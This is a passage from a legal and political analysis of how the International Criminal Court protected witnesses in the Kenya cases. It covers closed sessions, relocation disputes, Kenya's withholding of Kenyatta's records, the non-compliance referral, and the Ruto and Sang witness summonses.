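When a witness's name is disclosed to the defence, Rule 87 allows judges to forbid the parties to pass it on, and in this case a protocol also governed how each side could contact the other's witnesses. But defence lawyers still have to investigate the witness, so they ask the accused what he knows about the person and send investigators to places where the person lived. Even when everyone follows the rules and asks careful questions, villagers can work out who has been talking to the court.

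Open Society Justice Initiative's *Witness Interference in Cases before the International Criminal Court* (2016), a survey of public court documents and other open sources, found that in several ICC cases people made malign attempts to contact witnesses shortly after the Prosecution had shared identifying information with the defence. In some cases other than the Kenya ones, the court responded by monitoring or restricting the communications of accused people in its detention centre. Defence teams objected, partly because prosecutors could learn about their strategy. The court could not do this in the Kenya cases because the accused had come voluntarily and remained free.

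### Pseudonyms, distortion and closed sessions

Once a trial opens, the court's secrecy measures mostly hide a witness's identity from the public. Rule 87 lets judges remove a name from public records, assign a pseudonym, disguise a witness's face and voice, or hear testimony in private. The accused and the defence lawyers still know who is testifying and can question the witness. These measures protect a witness from strangers who might recognise them on television, but offer little protection from associates of the accused who have already learned the witness's name.

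The first witness in the Ruto and Sang trial, P-0536, began testifying on 17 September 2013. International Justice Monitor's *Judges Caution That It Is an Offense to Reveal a Witness Identity* (2013) describes how the court protected her identity. Court staff drew the curtains of the public gallery and stopped the live stream whenever she entered or left. A screen hid her from the gallery while she spoke, and the broadcast blurred her face and distorted her voice. The judges went into private session for the parts of her testimony most likely to identify her.

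She testified publicly about the burning of the church at Kiambaa, and several Kenyan television stations carried the session live. Within hours, according to *Anger after Kenyan ICC trial witness outed online*, an AFP report published by Fox News, viewers were guessing at her identity on Twitter and other social media. By the next day, scores of posts purported to name her. A blogger and a tabloid newspaper's website published photographs said to be of her, and several commenters called her a liar.

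People may have identified her from her testimony, from a leak or from both. Voice distortion doesn't hide the details of a witness's story, and someone who knew the survivors of a well-known attack might need only a few of them to recognize her. Protecting a survivor is therefore similar to protecting an insider witness, because the more closely either describes what happened, the fewer people the witness could be.

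P-0536 did not testify on 18 September as planned. The prosecution lawyer Anton Steynberg asked for a closed session, and the judges spent most of the day hearing the parties in private. In the afternoon the presiding judge, Chile Eboe-Osuji, read out a public warning. According to the ICC's *Ruto and Sang Case* (2013), he told journalists, bloggers and social media users that revealing a protected witness's identity, trying to reveal it or spreading such information was an offence, and he promised that the court would investigate and prosecute. Article 70 allows up to five years in prison or a fine for interfering with witnesses.

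The Prosecution then asked for the rest of P-0536's testimony to be heard in private. Both defence teams objected. Ruto's lawyer, Karim Khan, argued that his client had a right to have the prosecution's "lies" heard in public, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Kenya Trial Moves Behind Closed Doors*. The judges granted the request, as UPI (2013) reported on 19 September.

The closed session met the judges' most immediate need, as P-0536 went on testifying into October. It kept further clues out of the broadcast but could not remove the name and photographs from the internet. It also had a drawback in Kenya, where the accused men's supporters were already presenting the trial as a foreign political project. Viewers who had seen the first witness begin her testimony could not watch the defence challenge her.

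The threat of prosecution was weaker than it sounded. As Prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo promised that the court would catch people who attacked witnesses online. The academic Helen Hintjens later said in IWPR's *ICC Cases Threatened by Social Media Leaks* that taking a Twitter user to court was possible but very difficult. None of the three Kenyans whom the court publicly sought under Article 70 was charged with exposing P-0536.

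On the day of the warning, the judges also heard arguments about the Kenyan parliament's votes to leave the court. Steynberg said that the votes had made witnesses more afraid, and asked for limited courtroom protection for all of them. Until then, the judges had decided witness by witness. Khan replied that parliament had passed a similar motion in December 2010 without affecting the case, and that such debates were part of a healthy democracy. The victims' lawyer, Wilfred Nderitu, thought that parliament had in effect told witnesses that they were on their own. Blanket protection would have spared witnesses from wondering, until shortly before they testified, whether the judges would hide their faces. But it would also have closed more of the trial to the public to protect witnesses who did not need it.

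Closed sessions also depend on the court's own staff. In early 2016, during the trial of Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, the names of several protected witnesses reached the public gallery from a hearing that should have been private, and recordings appeared on YouTube. The Open Society Justice Initiative attributed the incident to human error and called for better training, supervision and workloads.

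### Emergency response

The Registry runs an emergency response system for witnesses in immediate danger. A witness calls a 24-hour hotline, and local partners take the caller to a safe place nearby. The Registry's protection officers then assess the threat and decide whether the witness needs further protection. The partners are paid security personnel or people with security experience. They do not know in advance who might call, so a corrupt partner would have no list of witnesses to sell.

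The court's hotline system covers only defined areas where several witnesses live, and it needs regular training and testing. In Uganda, the national police helped to run it. That arrangement would have been hard to rely on in Kenya once two of the accused led the government that controlled the police, and even a well-run hotline would have required frightened witnesses to trust whoever came when they called.

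The system can respond to a threat within hours, but only after the witness calls the emergency number, so it is also of little use to witnesses who are hiding something from the court. By his own account, P-0397 was hiding a bribe, and the death threats began the month before he went back to the Prosecution.

### Relocation and the Katanga ruling

The strongest measure is the ICC Protection Programme, which moves witnesses and their close relations away from the threat, often to another country. The unit considers it a last resort because it severely disrupts people's lives. Either the Prosecution or defence lawyers can apply on a witness's behalf. The unit interviews the witness and the family and makes its own assessment, and the Registrar decides whether to admit them. The full criteria are confidential.

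Prosecutors and the unit disagreed early on about how much danger a witness had to be in to qualify for protection. Before the Lubanga trial, the Prosecution wanted to eliminate "all foreseeable risks" and said that 35 of its 37 witnesses needed the unit's protection. The unit required a high likelihood that someone would harm or kill the witness unless the court acted. In April 2008 the trial judges supported the unit's approach and criticised the Prosecution for making many of its applications far too late. The judges postponed the trial because prosecutors could not safely disclose the identities of witnesses the unit had rejected.

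At about the same time, prosecutors relocated witnesses without the Registry in the case against two other Congolese militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo. The Registrar had rejected several applications for protection, but prosecutors believed that four of the witnesses were in danger and moved them anyway. They called this "preventive relocation" and argued that Article 68 gave them a special duty to protect their witnesses. A pre-trial judge ordered them to stop and excluded evidence from two of the four. Prosecutors then withdrew a charge of sexual slavery, apparently because they could not support it without those two. The Registry later admitted both to its protection programme, on the ground that the unauthorised moves had created new dangers.

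The Prosecution appealed and lost. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008), issued on 26 November, a majority held that the Victims and Witnesses Unit is responsible for relocating witnesses. According to Eikel, the appeals judges recognised that the Prosecutor had a more general mandate to protect witnesses, and held that judges would have the final say if the two offices disagreed. Judges Georghios Pikis and Daniel Nsereko dissented. They read Article 68 as the main provision on protection and thought that giving the Registrar exclusive control contradicted its plain words. As a result of the judgment, according to Gillett's *Protective measures*, the Prosecution may not relocate witnesses to third countries on its own.

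The majority's rule is easiest to defend at trial. If prosecutors could relocate witnesses abroad, the defence could say that they were paying for testimony. A neutral office can apply the same test to witnesses from both sides. But prosecutors know their witnesses best and may be the first to hear of a threat, and under the rule they cannot relocate a witness themselves when the Registry refuses.

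Relations between the offices improved after 2008. They began consulting earlier, and in March 2011 the Prosecutor and Registrar signed a confidential protocol on their respective roles. Disputes still arose in Kenya. In early 2013 the Prosecution asked the trial judges to review a decision by the Registrar about a witness known as P-24. The judges ruled on 5 March, with Eboe-Osuji dissenting, and were still considering the question of an appeal in late April, less than five months before the trial began.

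Relocation was too slow to stop the recruiters in Kenya, and its main test did not fit what they were doing. In 2008 an assessment took at least two to three months on average, while P-0397 signed an affidavit nineteen days after his first visitor came. The test was whether someone was likely to harm or kill the witness, which was a poor measure of the risk that someone would offer the witness money. The programme could move a witness out of an attacker's reach but could not make an offer of several million shillings less attractive.

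### Finding a country to take them

The ICC has no territory where it can resettle witnesses. Rule 16 allows the Registrar to negotiate confidential relocation agreements with states. Eikel reported that the court sent 210 diplomatic notes asking for help and received 31 replies. Ten states signed framework agreements and two others accepted arrangements for specific cases. As of 2010, the court's success rate for relocations was no higher than 40 per cent.

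The Registrar created a special fund in 2009 to make relocation easier by letting one state pay for another to host a witness. At a court seminar in 2010, a Belgian representative objected that a host country with no financial stake would have less reason to integrate the newcomers. The court also tried cheaper options. In an "assisted move", for instance, it helped a family who faced no immediate threat to their lives move to a third country and supported them for a limited time until they could provide for themselves.

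Relocation places remained scarce. By 2016, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative, accepted witnesses sometimes waited months or years in temporary accommodation while the court looked for a permanent host. A family in that position has given up its home and income without knowing where it will live, so it is harder to refuse a caller who offers money, a house and a way to go home.

### Relatives and fellow witnesses

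The programme can admit a witness's close relatives, and the unit's duties extend to other people whom the testimony puts at risk. But the programme cannot move everyone a witness cares about. The external experts found that people had contacted relatives of Kenyan witnesses and intimidated or pressured them into persuading the witnesses to stop cooperating.

Relocation also affected the evidence. The experts noted that some witnesses had lived in the same places for long periods and might have discussed their accounts and influenced one another. An honest witness who hears a neighbour describe a meeting several times may later have trouble separating the neighbour's memory from their own. Their matching statements then look like corroboration even though they come from one source. The experts concluded that the Prosecution had even more reason to check these accounts independently.

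Living together would also have made the recruiters' work easier, because one bribed witness could lead them to the rest. Spreading people out reduces both problems, but it requires more host countries, staff and money, and it leaves families more isolated. The court already had few places to choose from.

### Does protection buy testimony?

Defence lawyers had a different objection, that relocation might give people a reason to invent evidence. Khan told Mcgonigle Leyh (2014), in *A Practitioner's Perspective on the Kenya I and Kenya II Cases*, that people from a Kenyan slum might understandably tell false stories for a green card, a European visa or a better life. He gave the interview a week before his opening statement in the Ruto trial and promised to examine the issue witness by witness. He also dismissed the Prosecution's complaints about intimidation as a smokescreen for poor investigation.

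The incentive is real and would be strongest for the poorest witnesses. In February 2015 the trial judges sent the Netherlands a request about the asylum application records of some prosecution witnesses. P-0495 made a similar claim about incentives from the Prosecution, but the judge in the Gicheru case found it implausible.

Receiving a benefit from witness protection does not show that a witness lied. An honest witness against a powerful politician would need to leave home just as urgently as a dishonest one, and probably more so. The Registry controls the protection programme and its unit can refuse applicants, so a prosecutor cannot guarantee anyone a place. This is only a partial safeguard, because a witness may still hope to be accepted and shape a story accordingly. The best check is to compare testimony with documents, telephone records and the accounts of people who have nothing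 to gain. The defence also needs to know what each witness has received in order to make its case.

Recruiters could promise witnesses cash within days and, in P-0613's case, government protection at home. The court offered a long assessment that could end in refusal or in relocation to a country the witness might not have chosen. It was often in a poor position to compete for witnesses who chose sides based on benefits.

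### The programme's record and condition

The court's witness unit was small for its task. In 2008 it had 38 permanent staff, 13 of them working on psychological and social support, and it covered several countries with armed conflict or recent violence. The equivalent offices of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia had 29 and 23 staff in 1999, each for one region. Human Rights Watch warned in 2008 that the court's unit lacked resources. It also found that threats in the Democratic Republic of Congo had increased after the hearing on the charges against Lubanga, which suggests that witnesses need more protection just as a case starts to succeed.

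In 2012, before the Kenya trial opened, Eikel wrote that none of the court's more than 500 witnesses seemed to have suffered serious harm because of their dealings with it. That was an achievement, but the Open Society Justice Initiative's 2016 survey, which covered allegations as well as proven cases, listed murder among the forms of interference reported in at least one case. Physical safety is also only part of what the court needs, because a witness can be safe and still take a bribe not to testify.

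The United States has since put pressure on the court itself. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorised sanctions against ICC officials over investigations involving American and Israeli nationals. By the end of that year, the United States had sanctioned the Prosecutor, both deputy prosecutors and several judges. The sanctions freeze any assets these officials have in the United States and generally prohibit Americans from providing services to them.

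The danger to witness protection is indirect but serious. The Registry has to pay for the flights, rent and living costs of people it relocates abroad, and it needs secure telephones and computers to stay in touch with them. If banks or technology companies decided that serving the court was too risky, protected families could lose support. States might also become more reluctant to host witnesses if doing so could cause trouble with the United States.

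Witnesses can need protection for many years after a case ends. Rule 18 provides for help after proceedings, as far as is reasonably appropriate, and the programme aims to integrate the people it relocates into their new countries. The case against Ruto ended in 2016, but he became president of Kenya in September 2022. A witness who left the Rift Valley to testify against him would have to weigh the risks of going home.

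## Kenya's cooperation and the withdrawal of the Kenyatta case

When witnesses withdraw, prosecutors can try to replace their testimony with bank statements, telephone records and other documents, which are not vulnerable to bribery or intimidation. In the Kenyatta case, most of these documents were in Kenya, where the government could seize them but ICC investigators could not. Kenyatta, the accused, led that government from April 2013.

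### Muthaura and Witness 4

The second Kenya case began to fail just before Kenyatta took office. On 11 March 2013, a week after the election, the Prosecution withdrew all charges against his co-accused, Francis Muthaura. Witness 4, whose credibility had collapsed, had taken back part of his evidence. Prosecutors also blamed Kenya's limited cooperation and its failure to help them uncover crucial evidence, according to the Coalition for the ICC.

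Prosecutors alleged that intermediaries had bribed and threatened Witness 4. The political scientist Gabrielle Lynch wrote in Nation's *What the ICC should learn from witness mess in Uhuru Hague case* (2015) that she recognised the name of one of these men. He had worked with Kenya's national human rights commission in early 2008 and developed its database of victims. Prosecutors also accused a lawyer on Kenyatta's defence team of involvement in approaches to three Mungiki insiders. Lynch remembered him as a victims' lawyer who had attended many of the Waki Commission's hearings, including closed ones.

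Lynch said she could not judge whether the allegations were true, and noted that prosecutors made them against Kenyatta's supporters and allies, not against Kenyatta himself. Her warning to the court is valid even if they are false. The Prosecution found many of its witnesses through Kenyan inquiries that had recorded their names before anyone could know how much protection they would need. Information from those inquiries leaked, and several people involved in them later joined Kenyatta's side, so no measure the ICC adopted in 2011 or 2012 could restore these witnesses' anonymity.

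### More witnesses lost, and a trial postponed

Witness 4 had also been important to the case against Kenyatta, and the Prosecution lost other witnesses after him. Human Rights Watch (2014) reported that three trial witnesses withdrew because they feared for their security, as did several people who had agreed to help at the pre-trial stage. The Prosecution acknowledged that it had no evidence of direct intimidation in these instances, but it asserted that unidentified people had tried to persuade three other witnesses to recant or withdraw, including by offering bribes. All three withdrew. The Prosecution also alleged that members of the Mungiki had disappeared or been killed. Kenyatta's lawyers also alleged interference with potential defence witnesses, and the conduct of one prosecution witness came under investigation.

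Interference does not explain the loss of every witness. One key insider confessed to giving false testimony. On 19 December 2013, with the trial due to open in February, the Prosecution removed a witness from its list and asked for a postponement. It admitted that its remaining evidence fell below the standard required for trial.

The Prosecution asked for time to obtain Kenyatta's financial and other records, which it hoped would supply new evidence. On 31 March 2014 the judges granted what they described as an exceptional extension, setting a new trial date of 7 October and telling both sides to report on progress every two months. They found a "substantial unexplained delay" on Kenya's part, but also had serious concerns about how promptly and thoroughly the Prosecution had investigated.

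### The demand for records

The prosecution accused Kenyatta of helping to organise and finance the attacks in Nakuru and Naivasha. Records of payments, calls and vehicles might have connected him to the attackers without any insider's help, or might have shown no connection.

Prosecutors first asked Kenya for the records in April 2012, about a year before Kenyatta became president. According to Human Rights Watch, his administration continued to stall, as the previous government had. Kenyatta's election therefore cannot fully explain the delay, although he had been deputy prime minister in the previous government.

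A revised request of 8 April 2014 listed eight kinds of records, most covering June 2007 to mid-December 2010. In July the judges ruled that the request was relevant, specific and necessary. The ICC's *Decision on Prosecution's application for a finding of non-compliance* (2014), issued on 3 December, shows what Kenya had supplied by then.

| Records sought | What Kenya supplied | The judges' assessment |
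|---|---|---|
| Companies and trusts in which Kenyatta had an interest | Nothing | Lack of capacity did not fully explain the failure |
| Land transfers | Nothing | Lack of capacity did not fully explain the failure |
| Tax returns | Confirmation that he was not registered for value added tax, and summaries of his income tax, but no returns | Below the standard of good faith |
| Vehicles | Records of vehicles whose registration numbers his lawyers had volunteered | Treated as complied with |
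| Bank statements | Three or four months of statements, with his consent | Below the standard of good faith |
| Foreign exchange | Confirmation that a register of transactions above $10,000 contained none in his name | Treated as complied with |
| Telephone numbers, call data and mobile money transfers | Nothing | Below the standard of good faith |
| Intelligence files on his activities | Confirmation that none existed | Complied with in full |

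The missing company records weakened most of the other answers. The Prosecution wanted tax, bank, land, vehicle and foreign exchange records for both Kenyatta and his businesses, and nobody could search for the business records without first identifying the businesses. For instance, an answer showing no foreign exchange transactions in Kenyatta's own name did not establish whether one of his companies had moved money abroad.

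### Kenya's case

Kenya's Attorney General, Githu Muigai, told the judges that the government had done its best and had cooperated fully. He argued that the request was defective because prosecutors were asking Kenya to find evidence that they should have found themselves. He said officials could have produced the matching records within 72 hours if they had been given land reference numbers, vehicle registrations or telephone numbers. He also argued that Kenya was not a party to the case and had no duty to investigate it. The government could not bypass its own laws, he said, and the communications regulator had advised that call data required a court order.

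Some of Kenya's position was reasonable. The judges agreed that the primary responsibility for investigating lay with the Prosecution. Kenya's company registry held about 2 million files, which could not be searched by a person's name. Telephone companies had no legal duty to register their subscribers in 2007. The Prosecution admitted that it could not challenge what the company and land registries had told it.

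But Kenya was asking for details that the Prosecution was trying to discover. The land ministry required the title certificate and a map of the plot to search for land that Kenyatta had transferred. The judges did a quick search and found that Kenyan companies had to file details of their directors' other directorships, so one company linked to Kenyatta could have led investigators to others. They could not see why neither Kenya nor the Prosecution had tried this. Prosecutors had also suggested looking at stamp duty payments and at registers of office holders' interests, and Kenya gave no adequate explanation for ignoring these suggestions.

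The judges pointed out that a telephone company may have billing records for a customer it never had to register, but Kenya never gave a clear answer about such records. It also failed to say whether anyone in government had kept a list of contact numbers for cabinet ministers, who included Kenyatta at the time of the violence. Although its own regulator said that a court order was necessary, Kenya took no meaningful steps to compel anyone to produce the data.

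Some of Muigai's remarks suggested that the difficulties were more than administrative. In February 2014, he said he would comply if the court had "a proper defendant, properly presented" before it. In July, he commented on the strength of the Prosecution's evidence and complained that the request for records came on the eve of trial. The judges called such considerations inappropriate and irrelevant. If a state could withhold records until it was satisfied with the charges, it would be deciding the case in place of the court.

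Kenyatta's lawyers felt that they had received too little credit for volunteering vehicle details and agreeing to the release of three months of bank statements. They stopped volunteering material, arguing that a defendant should not have to prove his innocence. Like any defendant, Kenyatta was entitled to withhold his bank statements, but the government he led as president was still obliged by treaty to obtain them. The judges held that this duty did not depend on his consent, although in practice Kenya had relied heavily on that consent.

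The victims' lawyer, Fergal Gaynor, accused Kenya of deliberately interfering with the collection of evidence, in line with a campaign by the accused to end the case. The judges did not adopt this accusation or find that Kenyatta had told anyone to withhold records. His lawyers denied that he influenced the government's dealings with the court and cited the independence of Kenya's public bodies. Simon Allison rejected that defence in ISS Today's *THINK AGAIN* (2014), arguing that only an exceptionally brave official would hand over anything that might incriminate the head of state. If he was right, officials would have withheld such records without an order from Kenyatta.

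### The withdrawal

By October 2014 the Prosecution considered its talks with Kenya deadlocked and wanted the trial postponed until the government complied. It also conceded that it was "in a position of speculation" about what the missing records might show. The judges therefore had a case that prosecutors could not prove, and might not be able to prove even with every document they had requested.

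On 3 December the judges refused to postpone the trial further. They also rejected a defence request to end the case and gave the Prosecution a week to withdraw the charges or show that its evidence had improved enough to go to trial (ICC, 2014). Prosecutor Fatou Bensouda withdrew the charges two days later. Jennings (2014), in *ICC Prosecutor Drops Case Against Kenyan President*, described the case as the first in which a sitting head of state had come close to trial.

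An indefinite postponement would have put pressure on Kenya, but it would have been unfair to Kenyatta. He had been a suspect since December 2010, and keeping the charges open without enough evidence for a trial would have denied him a chance to clear his name. The judges ended the proceedings on 13 March 2015. According to a press release in the ICC Legal Tools Database, they left the protective measures for witnesses and victims in force, since people who had spoken against a president were still in danger.

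### How the court deals with a state that does not cooperate

The court's remedy for non-cooperation is Article 87(7) of the Rome Statute. If a member state's failure to comply with a request prevents the court from exercising its functions and powers, judges may make a formal finding and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, the body in which the member states meet each year. If the Security Council sent the situation to the court, the referral goes to the Council. The Kenya situation came before the court on the Prosecutor's own initiative, so judges could refer the matter only to the Assembly.

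Judges had used the article against Malawi, Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo for failing to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The Kenya application, which the Prosecution filed in November 2013, was the first about a failure to provide evidence. It is usually clear whether a state has arrested someone, but a state asked for evidence can provide some of it and explain why it has not provided the rest.

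The trial judges therefore applied the article in stages, first asking whether Kenya had failed to comply at all. They presumed that states act in good faith, put the burden on the Prosecution, and were willing to excuse trivial failures and a genuine lack of capacity. Even so, they concluded that Kenya's conduct as a whole fell short of good faith cooperation and "reached the threshold of non-compliance".

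The judges also found that Kenya's failure to cooperate had compromised the Prosecution's ability to investigate thoroughly and their own ability to establish the truth. Bensouda later quoted both findings in a public statement on Kenya's cooperation.

The judges still refused to make the formal finding or refer Kenya to the Assembly. They thought a referral would cause more delay and was unlikely to help a case whose evidence was already inadequate. They were not persuaded that they had tried every measure available to them. They also faulted the Prosecution for being slow to follow up its 2012 request and too ready to accept Kenya's explanations. In their view, a referral intended as a punishment should not be used to make up for deficiencies in an investigation.

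Kevin Heller, a law professor, told Jennings that the decision was "baffling". He asked how judges would get governments to cooperate if they would not use the little power they had. His objection is strong because a reader of the decision could conclude that a state may breach its obligations without consequence as long as the prosecutors have also performed badly. The trial judges' criticism of the Prosecution was well founded, but it was much more relevant to whether the case should continue than to whether to tell other states that Kenya had not met its obligations.

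The Prosecution appealed. It argued that the trial judges had to refer Kenya once they had found that it failed to comply and that this had obstructed the court. Alternatively, it argued that if the judges did have a choice, they had based it on the wrong considerations. Kenya asked the appeals judges to dismiss the appeal. The victims and a Kenyan civil society group, the Africa Centre for Open Governance, also made submissions.

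On 19 August 2015 the five appeals judges unanimously reversed the decision not to refer Kenya. In the ICC's *Judgment on the Prosecutor's appeal* (2015), they held that trial judges have discretion over both whether to make a finding of non-compliance and whether to refer the state. Trial judges may consider the same factor in both decisions but must treat it consistently. International Justice Monitor's *Appeals Chamber Reverses Trial Chamber's Decision to Not Refer Kenya to ASP* (2015) quotes the appeals judges' findings that the trial judges erred by not properly addressing whether judicial measures were exhausted, and by inconsistently assessing the sufficiency of the evidence and the Prosecutor's conduct. For example, the trial judges had held that Kenya's failure to cooperate impaired their search for the truth, but then declined to refer Kenya partly because the missing records might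 have made no difference.

The Prosecution had asked the appeals judges to refer Kenya themselves, but they sent the question back to the trial judges. On 19 September 2016, in a second decision on the same application, the trial judges found that Kenya had failed to comply and referred it to the Assembly. By then, nearly three years had passed since the Prosecution filed the application and more than four since it first asked for the records, and the case for which it wanted them had been over for eighteen months.

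The member states imposed no penalty on Kenya. The Rome Statute does not specify what the Assembly should do with a referral, and in 2011 the Assembly's executive committee had mentioned only "political and diplomatic efforts". Jennings predicted in 2014 that a referral would probably have little effect. Kenya's government risked its president's conviction if it handed over the records. Withholding them led to an adverse ruling long after the charges had been withdrawn. Even an innocent president might have withheld the records on his lawyers' advice, so Kenya's conduct is poor evidence of what they contained.

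### The campaign to stop the cases

Kenya spent much of 2013 pressing the states that would have had to put pressure on it. It wanted the UN Security Council to use Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which lets the Council suspend an ICC investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time. The African Union backed the request, arguing that Kenya's leaders were needed at home after the terrorist attack on Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre that September. On 15 November 2013, seven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a deferral and eight abstained, so the resolution failed, two votes short of the nine it needed.

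Kenya's diplomats had more success within the African Union. In October 2013 Kenyatta addressed an extraordinary summit in Addis Ababa and expressed concern, "if not outrage", over how the ICC had handled all its cases. His government described the court as "the toy of declining imperial powers" and raised the possibility that African states would leave it together. The summit issued a strong statement against the cases. Human Rights Watch replied that Ruto and Kenyatta's allies had once called for the ICC to step in.

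Kenya also sought to change the treaty, which gives heads of state no immunity. At the Assembly in November 2013, Muigai asked why sitting presidents could not have the protection that many national legal systems give them. He denied that Kenya was a reluctant participant and told delegates that it cooperated out of "respect for a court of law", according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. A president who spends months in a courtroom abroad cannot easily govern, which is a serious argument for immunity. But immunity that began on election day would also give suspects a strong reason to run for office. The Kenya Human Rights Commission, a non-governmental group, reminded delegates that neither Kenyatta nor Ruto had held his current office when the court first pursued him.

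An amendment would also have needed ratification by seven-eighths of the member states. *Kenyan Attorney General Lashes Out at ICC* reported that Norway's delegation ruled out changing the provision on immunity but was open to practical solutions, such as letting defendants attend by video link. The Assembly took this approach, approving video attendance, allowing judges to excuse high officials from attending, and making it possible to hold hearings outside The Hague. Kenya again proposed immunity for heads of state and senior officials at the Assembly of December 2014, but the treaty did not change.

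Kenya lost its bids for deferral and immunity, and the judges' decisions, rather than diplomacy, ended the Kenyatta case. The effect of Kenya's diplomatic campaign on the records dispute is harder to measure. The researcher Mark Kersten told Jennings that no Western state had been prepared to champion justice in Kenya. The United States and Britain had security and economic interests in East Africa, and many governments were anxious to keep African members in the court. Because Kenya's partners were unwilling to press it, the Prosecution could turn only to the judges.

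### Kenya's proposals in 2026

Kenya's public tone towards the court later softened. In 2023, Kenya told the Assembly that it was honoured to take part (Republic of Kenya, 2023). In May 2026, President Ruto, whose own trial had ended ten years earlier, launched the candidacy of Njoki Ndung'u, a Kenyan Supreme Court judge, to become an ICC judge. He argued that Africans deserved strong representation on the bench because most of the court's cases had involved them (The Star, 2026). Ndung'u won a nine-year term beginning in 2027.

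The Assembly's 2026 session opened in The Hague on 30 November, while the court was under severe pressure from the United States. The court's president, Tomoko Akane, reported in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* (2026) that the United States had imposed sanctions on the ICC as an institution on 9 October, after previously targeting individual officials. The organisers had already moved the session from New York, partly because of the earlier sanctions and visa restrictions, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

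Musalia Mudavadi, Kenya's Prime Cabinet Secretary, used his speech to propose limits on the court's jurisdiction. The court can currently prosecute nationals of countries that never joined, such as the United States and Russia, for crimes on member states' territory. The Standard's *Kenya faces backlash over proposals to limit ICC powers* reports that Mudavadi wanted higher thresholds and more diplomatic consultation before prosecutors pursue such people. He also wanted a forum where non-members could negotiate their objections without pressure to join. The columnist Irungu Houghton, in *Why Musalia Mudavadi's proposals at The Hague threaten international accountability*, describes a stricter rule, under which the court could act against these nationals only with their governments' consent.

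Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called the speech shameful and accused Kenya of appeasing the United States, Russia and China. The head of Amnesty's Kenyan office, George Morara, said that Kenya could not credibly celebrate Ndung'u's election while promoting a consent rule that would shield non-members. Mudavadi presented the proposals as reform and said that Kenya was no longer a fierce opponent of the court. He has an argument, because a court that depends on American banks and technology companies may need some accommodation with Washington to keep working. But the consent rule would seriously weaken the court, because the governments most likely to refuse consent are those whose nationals it is investigating.

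Mudavadi's proposed consent rule for non-members would not have helped Kenyatta or Ruto, because Kenya had joined the court, but two of his other proposals could have. He called for structured legal discussions on the conflict between the Rome Statute and the immunity of sitting heads of state under customary international law, a question Kenya raised in 2013. He also argued that the ICC should step aside whenever a country conducts its own independent investigation. On 4 December allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that he had discussed the role of national courts with the ICC's acting prosecutor and deputy prosecutor.

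Kenya had tried to stop both cases in 2011 by arguing that its own authorities would deal with the violence. The ICC judges refused because Kenya could not show that it was actually investigating the six suspects. Under a looser rule, opening a file on each of them might have been enough. The court would then have had to judge whether those investigations were independent, and the government would again have held much of the evidence on that question.

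## Summonses and recanted statements in the Ruto and Sang trial

While the Prosecution was pressing Kenya for Kenyatta's records, it needed the government's help to get witnesses back in the Ruto and Sang trial. By the end of November 2013, several important witnesses had told the Prosecution that they would not testify, or had stopped responding. The Prosecution first asked the judges to force them to appear. When those who appeared recanted their statements to investigators, it asked the judges to admit those statements as evidence.

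### The power to summon

The Prosecution wanted eight witnesses in Kenya, including P-0397, P-0495 and P-0516, to testify. It said they had cooperated until early 2013 but changed their minds after it disclosed their identities to the defence between February and April. It did not accuse the defence lawyers of wrongdoing. According to International Justice Monitor's *Judges Order Eight Witnesses in Ruto and Sang Trial to Appear*, some withdrew through Kenyan lawyers and some reported bribe offers or intimidation.

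On 17 April 2014 two of the three trial judges, Chile Eboe-Osuji and Robert Fremr, ordered eight witnesses to testify by video link or at a location in Kenya. They asked Kenya to ensure that the witnesses appeared, by compulsion if necessary. They also told the government to provide security for the witnesses until they testified, according to Nation's *ICC orders eight witnesses to testify in Ruto-Sang case*. Ruto was Kenya's deputy president, so his government would be guarding people summoned to testify against him. The court had never tried to force anyone to testify, according to AFP's *ICC subpoenas eight Kenyan witnesses in Ruto trial*.

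Two provisions of the Rome Statute seemed to conflict. Article 64(6)(b) lets trial judges "require the attendance and testimony of witnesses", but Article 93(1)(e) obliges states to help by "facilitating the voluntary appearance" of witnesses. Kenya's Attorney General and the defence argued that the court could compel only a witness who was already in The Hague. A critic in Nairobi Law Monthly called the April decision surprising because lawyers had long read "voluntary" as a general ban on compulsion.

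The majority answered that, on this theory, a witness whom the court had brought to The Hague could go sightseeing instead of testifying. That example doesn't address Kenya's argument, because Kenya accepted that the judges could compel a witness who had been brought there. The majority's comparison with national courts is stronger. A Kenyan court can summon a witness in a theft case, and the ICC takes over from national courts when the crimes are far worse, so it would be strange if the ICC had less power to find out what happened.

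Judge Olga Herrera Carbuccia dissented. According to International Justice Monitor's *Judge Disagrees that Kenyan Government Can Compel Unwilling Witnesses to Appear*, she agreed that the judges could summon the witnesses but disagreed that Kenya had to enforce the summonses. She also noted that the Rome Statute contains no penalty for a witness who refuses to testify.

On 9 October 2014 five appeals judges unanimously upheld the order, on narrower grounds. The trial chamber's majority had relied heavily on implied powers, which are powers an institution needs to do its job. In ICC's *The Prosecutor v. William Samoei Ruto and Joshua Arap Sang* (2014), the appeals judges set that reasoning aside because the treaty already covered the question. They held that to "require" attendance is to create a legal obligation. The drafting records showed that states had inserted "voluntary" because many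 of their constitutions did not allow them to force a citizen to travel abroad for a trial. The negotiators had also discussed video links and hearings in the witness's own country as alternatives. Kenya's duty came from Article 93(1)(b), on the taking of evidence, which the judges read as covering testimony that the ICC itself hears in Kenya or by video link.

The ruling did not settle what would happen to a witness who ignored a summons. Kenya said that it would deliver the summonses, but that its International Crimes Act gave it no power to act against anyone who disobeyed one. It also thought it unfair to punish people who had believed they were taking part voluntarily. The Prosecution replied that a national law does not prohibit something merely by failing to mention it, and that its investigators routinely warned people that the court might call them. The appeals judges declined to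 examine Kenyan law. They said that the enforcing state should set the penalties for ignoring a summons, so if Kenya was right about its own law, nobody could enforce the witnesses' duty to appear. The court's own rules did allow it to fine a witness who appeared and then refused to answer.

### What the summoned witnesses said

The appeals judges had refused to suspend the order while they considered the appeal, so the hearings began before they ruled. The first summoned witness appeared on 1 September 2014. By the day of the appeal judgment, the group of summoned witnesses had grown to nine and four had testified, according to the ICC.

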